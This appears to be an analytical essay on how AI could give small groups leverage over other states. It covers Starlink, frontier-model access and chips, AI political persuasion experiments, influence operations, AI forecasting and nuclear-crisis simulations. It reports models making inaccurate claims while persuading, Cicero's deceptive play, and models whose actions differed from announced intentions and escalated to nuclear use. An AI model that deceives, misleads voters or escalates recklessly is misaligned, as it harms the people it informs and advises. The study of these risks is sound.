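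A second incident from the same month is disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Its sources said troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson that November, so even if the report is right, the shutdown delayed the advance but did not prevent it.

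American negotiators may have demanded a political concession from Ukraine in return for Starlink service, though Musk himself is not known to have done so. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a deal in April, but the United States had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for part of March, and the final terms were better for Ukraine than the early drafts. It is therefore hard to tell from this case what a threat to Starlink could achieve.

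Ukraine had few alternatives to Starlink. In April 2025 the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals there, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Governments gained some control by paying for the service. The Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023, and Poland paid for many of Ukraine's terminals. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals at Ukraine's request, which cut off Russian units that had been using the network. Musk's control affected both armies' operations, but nobody has shown that it changed either government's terms for peace.

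Farrell and Newman's theory concerns governments with authority over private hubs, but in the Crimean case Starlink's owner made the decision himself. Newman uses Starlink as an example of private firms taking over work that national agencies once did. This is better evidence for Newman's view than the comparison of Nvidia's market value with countries' annual output, which goes too far because it sets the price of a whole company against one year's production.

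### Access to frontier models

A developer can cut off access to a model faster than a government can stop a shipment. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. It cited national security and did not offer to restore access in return for a change in Chinese policy.

Developers also decide who gets new models first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to named partners, mostly American technology companies, and to about 40 other organisations it did not name. OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers and sold a more restricted version to customers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models for dangers, which is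 a much narrower use than running a foreign ministry or an army with them.

No public evidence shows that anyone has traded access to either model for a political concession, though such a bargain could have stayed secret and both models are new. Still, the idea that a developer could force a state into a treaty by withholding a frontier model remains untested.

Governments have come closer to such a trade with chips and investment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. American officials had taken part in the negotiations, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. A smaller power gave up some ties to a rival of the United States to get American technology, and it also got favourable terms. Under the November 2026 export rules, most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates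 still need a licence, but officials will presume in favour of approval, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Other middle powers are in a weaker position. The same rules require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rules came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips. Malaysia may have been trying to satisfy Washington, though it could also want the information for its own purposes.

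US allies worry about access too. In an article that Free Press Journal summarises, Emanuele Rossi argues that they need to know whether they can rely on AI systems that Washington could withhold on its own. A developer could also lose its government's trust, as Anthropic did when the Trump administration designated it a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use. Semafor reports that Europe, which has no cutting-edge AI firms, fears depending on both the United States and China.

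Open-weight models limit this dependence. Sudria's hospitals could switch to one within days if their staff had prepared. The bosses of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Such restrictions would protect their American sales, but Sudria could still download the models. Sudria would have more trouble if it rented its chips from a data centre that needed American approval.

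### Whether chokepoints wear out

Farrell and Newman expect the use of a chokepoint to weaken it, because targets and states that fear being next will build substitutes. They cite China, which began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips when the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018. They think American power would be most endangered if allies left, because European states control important hubs and could set up alternatives.

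The H200 episode supports this view. In 2022 a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips would have alarmed almost every large technology company in China. By 2026 the Chinese government was restricting purchases of chips that the United States was willing to sell, even though Chinese factories could not meet demand. It was evidently willing to give up some progress in AI for future independence. The United States can't gain leverage by threatening to withhold the H200 while China is turning it away, although it could still threaten to restrict China's access to rented computing power.

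The opposing view is that substitutes may arrive too late to matter. Suppose two states have one dispute a year, and a chokepoint raises the holder's chance of winning each one by 20 percentage points, but using it leads the target to build a substitute in three years. On average, the holder wins 0.6 more disputes (3 × 0.20) before losing the chokepoint. That is a poor return if the two states will be rivals for decades, but it could be an excellent one if those three years decide who leads in advanced AI, as they might if AI brought the rapid progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

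The argument from speed is strongest for chips. Liang's three-year shortage is long compared with the few months by which Chinese models trail American ones, and better algorithms don't make factories quick to build. The argument is weaker for models, since threatening to withhold one achieves little while open-weight models are only a few months behind. Minerals fall in between, because new refineries take years to build but a country with a good stockpile can wait for them.

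Fast progress in AI also gives a dependent state more to lose by giving in. If Sudria's government thought that the next three years would determine its future, it would have more reason to hold out, smuggle chips or retaliate. It could also sign an agreement to get the chips and break it once it had them. China could also do more harm to the United States by withholding minerals during such a race, because a pause in chip production would set American companies back further. A state that wanted to exploit its lead in AI would first need to secure its own supplies, which takes as long as it takes other states to build substitutes.

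## Persuasion: influence over what populations and leaders believe

Norland would not need to threaten anyone if Sudria's voters or ministers came to believe that the dam was a good idea. Persuasion requires no mines or refineries, and an AI model can discuss politics with millions of people at once. Amodei fears that an AI agent that had interacted with someone for years could brainwash them. Researchers have so far tested much milder persuasion, mostly in single conversations of about ten minutes.

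A small group could use AI to change beliefs in another country in three ways. It could run a covert campaign with fake accounts, invented journalists or forged recordings. It could build a bias into an assistant that people there already use. Or it could try to persuade the few officials who make a particular decision. These methods differ in how many people the group has to reach and how easily others can counter its influence.

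### Experiments with voters and experts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, describes the largest experiments. According to the preprint, there were 76,977 British participants, some of whom had more than one conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

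In the same week of December 2025, Nature published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on voters before real elections. According to Nature's press release, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports other samples of about 1,500 people in Canada, 2,100 in Poland and 500 in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants rated the candidates before and after talking to the chatbot, and knew it would try to persuade them.

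A third set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Both argued for the same ten British policies, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

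| Experiments | Compared with | Immediate shift, in points out of 100 | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 on average | 36 to 42% after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Rating before the conversation | 3.9 towards Harris, 2.3 towards Trump, among the other side's voters | About a third after one month |
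| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Rating before the conversation | About 10 | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | Non-political conversation | 12.9 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: people | Non-political conversation | 7.3 | 0.4 points, which could be chance |

The figures for the American shifts come from Science in Poland, and those for the Canadian and Polish shifts come from Smithsonian magazine. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The American shifts were probably small because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

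AI was more persuasive than every group of humans in the 2026 experiments. The elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of practice with the same AI. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been chance.

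In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake. The researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later and could not detect either effect.

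*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared AI conversations with campaign advertising. Talking to a model raised Americans' support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the conversations typically ran to seven turns while the video lasted at most a minute, so part of the difference may come from the extra time people spent talking to the model.

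### What makes the models persuasive

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying more information. In the 2026 experiments they wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. A model would probably lose much of its advantage in a televised debate that gave both sides equal time.

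In the 2025 British experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point in the British experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the fear that whoever has the most data about people can best persuade them. However, the models in the British experiments had only a few facts about each person, much less than a model could learn over the years of acquaintance Amodei has in mind.

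Models often made more errors when they gave more information. Across the British experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average setting. David Rand, a senior author of both the Science and the Nature papers, told Scientific American that a model which runs out of good evidence starts "grasping at straws". The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

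Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. If Norland's model falsely told Sudrian voters that the dam would double their water supply, many would not notice the error on their own. Sudria's newspapers and opposition parties might point it out, but nobody did this for the participants in the experiments.

The findings also suggest that a few people might struggle to keep this ability to themselves. Training a model with ten times as much compute added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attribute to the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by having a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, pick the best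 of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied partly on a large developer. Even so, Sudria could probably build a persuader nearly as good as Norland's, and the advantage would then go to whoever reached more voters.

### From one conversation to an election

Few people outside an experiment will spend ten minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate multiplies three numbers:

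**Shift in the result = effect on each person reached × share of voters reached × share of the effect that remains on election day**

Suppose a conversation persuades 10 in every 100 voters to switch to the party that Norland prefers, and 40 per cent of that effect remains when they vote. A covert campaign that reached 5 per cent of Sudria's voters would shift the result by 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 percentage points. An assistant that half the voters already used would shift it by 2 points if it made the same case to all of them.

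The 40 per cent figure matches the results of experiments that contacted people again after a month. In the 2026 experiments, only about 14 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so timing matters a great deal.

| Share of voters reached | Shift if 40% of the effect remains | Shift if 14% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |
| 13% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
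| 50% | 2 points | 0.7 points |

The middle row uses an estimate from Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, who found that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters used AI to look for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. That figure covers all assistants, so no single owner reached that many voters. Use has grown since then, but an assistant that discusses politics with half the electorate is still hypothetical.

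A shift of 2 points would decide many close elections. In Poland's 2025 presidential run-off, Karol Nawrocki won with 50.9 per cent, so the result would have changed if 0.9 per cent of voters had switched to his opponent. A shift of 0.2 points would not have changed that result, but it would have been more than enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of about 6 million and so won the presidency.

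Norland would rarely know in advance which elections would be that close. Suppose polls put Sudria's two parties level, and forecasts of a party's vote share typically miss by 3 points. A shift of 2 points towards Norland's preferred party would raise that party's chance of winning from 50 to about 75 per cent, while a shift of 0.2 points would raise it to about 53 per cent. If the preferred party has a 60 per cent chance of accepting the dam once in office and the other party has a 20 per cent chance, the larger shift would raise the overall chance of acceptance by about 10 percentage points and the smaller one by about 1, before anyone responded.

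These are high estimates of what a persuader could achieve. The experiments mostly measured opinions on a 100-point scale, and a 10-point change may leave many people's votes unchanged. Lin and colleagues found an effect of roughly 3 points for American presidential candidates. If a third of that remained, reaching half the electorate would shift the result by only about 0.5 points.

Almost any government could afford to use chatbots to shift a small share of votes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. In a country with 10 million voters, a shift of 0.2 points would mean persuading 20,000 people, at a cost of about $1 million to $1.5 million. Getting large numbers of people to talk to the chatbot is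 harder, which is why the paper concludes that chatbots do not yet pose a substantial threat.

### Foreign interference before AI

Foreign powers have often tried to influence elections by other means. In a 2016 article, the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's national election between 1946 and 2000. He estimated that this help raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average, and that open interventions worked better than covert ones.

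That is more than a covert AI campaign would achieve in the calculation above, but Levin counted more than persuasion. His cases include secret campaign funds and public promises or threats about aid, so they also reflect a superpower's wealth and force. The superpowers also chose where to intervene, often with a local party that wanted their help, so the same methods might achieve less in an election that an AI company picked at random. Still, Levin's result shows that a determined outsider can sometimes move enough votes to decide a close race.

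Fake accounts on social media have a weaker record. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign and examined which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, most of which was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. Their study does not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats, which American newspapers and television reported widely.

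Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024 over fears of such a campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round in November with about 23 per cent of the vote. The court acted two days before the run-off, after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him and suggested Russian involvement. Officials later barred Georgescu from standing, and the pro-European Nicușor Dan won the new election in May 2025.

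Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Russia's share of the effect is also unclear, because Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream party had paid for part of the online activity that ended up helping Georgescu. If Russia wanted Georgescu as president, the courts' response prevented that, but the annulment may have helped Russia if it mainly wanted Romanians to distrust their elections.

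### Influence operations that use AI

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that use its models, rating their reach on a six-level "breakout scale". None of the five operations in the first report rose above level 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda*. Two operations that OpenAI linked to China in June 2026 also had little or no effect. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the operations produced comments and cartoons about tariffs and data centres, subjects Americans were already arguing about.

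Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further. One from Iran used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that OpenAI rated it at level 4. The other, from Russia, was the first to reach level 5. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees did not know who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

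The Russian operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one took place. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament read about it and suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

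AI contributed little to this success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and the campaign spread because they had deceived real schools and researchers. They also asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim as their own work, so their account of their achievements is unreliable.

OpenAI's scale for rating influence campaigns measures how far they spread, and a story can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. OpenAI can examine only users of its own products, so its reports probably miss careful operators who run open-weight models.

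The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test of AI in campaigning. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-made advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. More than 90 per cent of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. For example, three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another.

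This is evidence that cheap AI video cannot overcome a strong national swing. It doesn't show that the advertisements had no effect, because the losers might have lost by more without them. Many of the advertisements were also obviously fake, and none could hold a conversation, which is how AI was most persuasive in the experiments. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

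### Bias in widely used assistants

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics, so the owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could gain influence even if rival campaigns had equal access to them, because the companies decide which positions a model will argue for. Control over a popular chatbot is the route most likely to give influence to a small group, since a few people at a company can change the instructions for every user at once.

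Some experiments suggest that a slanted AI assistant can change opinions without openly arguing for a position. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose writing assistant favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with models that nobody had told to persuade them. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Both studies measured opinions soon afterwards, so they don't show how long the changes lasted.

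Users may notice a crude bias quickly. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. People spotted the pattern within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A subtler slant, such as mentioning the dam's benefits first and its drawbacks last, would be harder to detect. It would probably also persuade fewer people than the open, fact-filled argument in the experiments, so the 10-point effect in the calculation may be much too high for this kind of slant.

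Outsiders can bias an assistant too. In October 2026 a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Neither company chose to spread them, and Talarico won. Most assistants seem to resist well-known falsehoods better than new ones. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, found in 2026 that chatbots consistently rejected popular conspiracy theories about elections. But most of them could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

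There is no public evidence that the owner of a major assistant has slanted it to win a concession from a foreign government. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, because they cannot see a company's training data or all the instructions it gives the assistant.

### Persuading officials

Small persuasive effects can matter more when only a handful of people make the decision. Suppose Sudria's cabinet has 11 members, 6 of whom oppose the dam. If each opponent independently has a 10 per cent chance of changing their mind and the supporters stay firm, the chance that at least one switches and reverses the majority is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). The same 10 per cent effect on a twentieth of the electorate hardly moved the election. Persuading officials also works in states without free elections, where voters' opinions carry less weight.

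Officials are probably harder to persuade than the people in the experiments. They have advisers, know the subject and may lose their jobs if they give way. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less, which suggests that knowledge helps only a little. But the participants were members of the public with nothing to lose by changing their minds, and none of the experiments tested ministers, diplomats or generals. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced negotiators and politicians might be better persuaders than the people they recruited.

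Attempts to deceive officials with AI can be convincing, but none is known to have changed a government's policy. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, held a live video call with an AI-made imitation of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The Senate's security office said the attempt stood out for its technical sophistication, but Cardin grew suspicious of the caller's questions and ended the call. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed. The nearest thing to a success is the Polish politician's reaction to the Peruvian school event, but he only made a suggestion, and he may well have held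 that view already.

### Rivals and attention

Sceptics argue that better persuasion will change little because people mostly keep the beliefs they have, pay little attention to politics and also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each person, so a mediocre message that is widely seen can change more minds than a brilliant one that hardly anyone reads. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from AI, although studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-made makes it less persuasive.

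Competition is probably the sceptics' best argument against control by a small group. If Sudria's government reached the same voters with an equally persuasive model, the two effects might roughly cancel out. Direct evidence for this is limited, because none of the main experiments let a rival answer the model before participants gave their final rating.

The owner of a dominant assistant would face less of this competition. Sudrians would come to the assistant with questions, so it would already have their attention. They might also use it to check what their government had told them about the dam, and would then hear Norland's version last. Over a year they might have dozens of such conversations. Repetition could sustain or strengthen an effect, but it could also bore or annoy people, and the experiments on single conversations cannot show which would happen.

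This reply depends on the assistant being dominant in Sudria, on users not noticing the slant, and on the government not stopping it. A government can act quickly, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023 when it got ChatGPT taken offline there for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Sudria could do the same and recommend an open-weight assistant instead. But it would first have to discover the slant, and if Norland introduced it only in the last weeks before the election, Sudria might not find it until after the vote.

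## Foresight and strategy: AI as an adviser to those in power

A leader who can withhold supplies and persuade voters still has to decide how to combine these tools. If Norland's president cut off the AI models in Sudria's hospitals a month before an election there, she might ruin her own campaign to win over Sudria's voters. To avoid such mistakes, she needs to forecast the effects of each action. The "virtual Bismarck" that Amodei describes would make these forecasts for her and might find strategies that nobody has thought of.

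Such an adviser would need at least four things:

- Information, such as what Sudria's ministers privately want and which coalition parties are close to leaving.
- A causal model, meaning an account of what would change if Norland acted differently.
- Forecasts accurate enough to rank one plan above another.
- People or systems to carry out its advice.

The real Bismarck lost the last of these in 1890, when Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him. The new government let his secret treaty with Russia lapse, and within four years Russia had allied with France, which Bismarck had worked for two decades to keep isolated.

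AI is already good at gathering public information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. AI can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week.

### AI against expert forecasters

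Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores as follows:

- If the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- If it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

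The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

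The institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. *Not So Fast* also suggests that AI systems may copy the prediction-market prices they can see. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

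Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price by August. An AI system that merely copied the price could therefore do about as well as the superforecasters on questions that have one. Such a system would be little use as a strategic adviser, because secret plans have no market price. If Norland's president wanted to know whether a quiet offer to one of Sudria's coalition parties would bring down the government, the AI would have to estimate the probability itself.

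Metaculus, a forecasting platform, offers a more recent comparison. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems, which cannot see the professionals' answers. The table uses figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus and Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the AI team typically gave the actual result a probability 18 per cent lower than the professionals did.

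| Tournament | AI team's score against professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best professionals still outperform the best individual AI systems. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual system, down from nine in the spring.

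On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the ten best humans in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer one.

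By late 2026, AI had therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, mostly on questions that would be settled within months. A small group does not have this foresight to itself. Many of the best systems come from small companies that build on other developers' models, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind those systems. One forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8, so Sudria's foreign ministry could afford thousands of them.

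### Predicting what an action will do

A good forecast of events can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose Sudria's government is weak half the time, and a weak government accepts dams with probability 0.6 while a strong one accepts them with probability 0.2. Threats make no difference to either. But Norland picks its moments, and threatens 80 per cent of weak governments and only 20 per cent of strong ones. The chance that Sudria accepts is then:

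- After a threat: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- Without a threat: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

An AI that predicted 52 and 28 per cent would be perfectly calibrated. But a president would be wrong to attribute the 24-point gap to threats, because threats have no effect in this example.

In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, AI did worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 researchers there told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. One way to estimate cause and effect more closely is to compare only cases in which other circumstances, such as the strength of Sudria's government, are the same. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to estimate but not for an AI. The method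 works only if the list includes every circumstance that matters.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* claims that its system can predict the effects of a decision if one person makes it, gives the AI all the relevant context, acts soon and cannot easily reverse course. These conditions make sense, because if the AI already knows everything the president knows, her choice gives it no further evidence about Sudria. They also suit a president with five advisers better than a parliament of hundreds. But FutureSearch sells the system, and a president who knew little about Sudria would still get a vague forecast.

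Forecasts of a decision's effects are hard to check because nobody can rerun a real crisis with, for example, a threat left out. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. The game is simpler than world politics, so a good result there would only be a first step.

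### Cicero and simulated nuclear crises

An adviser also has to account for other people's plans. In 2022 Meta tested an AI called Cicero in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then move their armies and fleets at the same time, and no promise is binding. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own moves and wrote messages that matched those moves. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

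Later research suggests that Cicero won mainly through good tactics. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games and found that it consistently outplayed people but was worse at deception and persuasion. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a visible board, so Cicero never had to estimate how many armies France had or what France was trying to win.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a less tidy setting, a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.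 The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. These totals hide a large difference between games with and without a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
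|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. But the models often failed to foresee GPT-5.2's sudden attacks as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude had almost won and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. An adviser with a good record in calm periods might therefore fail in a crisis. Semafor reports that leading Chinese researchers think AI is already speeding up decisions and leaving less room for diplomacy, so more real crises could resemble the games with deadlines.

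Threats worked poorly. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. That would be a serious fault in an adviser on the river dispute, which Norland might settle at little loss by offering Sudria some water.

Payne also describes an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models responded significantly more aggressively than national security experts to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models behaved differently in commercial bargaining. In a 2025 competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators reached more deals, while dominant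 ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value. The instructions evidently matter a great deal, so a model's aggression in one simulation may not be a fixed trait.

The same caution applies to the personalities Payne attributes to the models. He calls Gemini "The Madman", but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini made several of its remarks about the value of unpredictability while playing that leader. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

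The models played only one another, and one of them had to win, so the win rates do not show that AI would outperform a foreign minister. The games also left out much of what restrains real leaders, such as facing voters, persuading reluctant generals and living with the consequences of a nuclear strike. A simulation can reveal faults in a possible adviser, such as a refusal to compromise, but it cannot measure how much the adviser would change the outcome of a real dispute.

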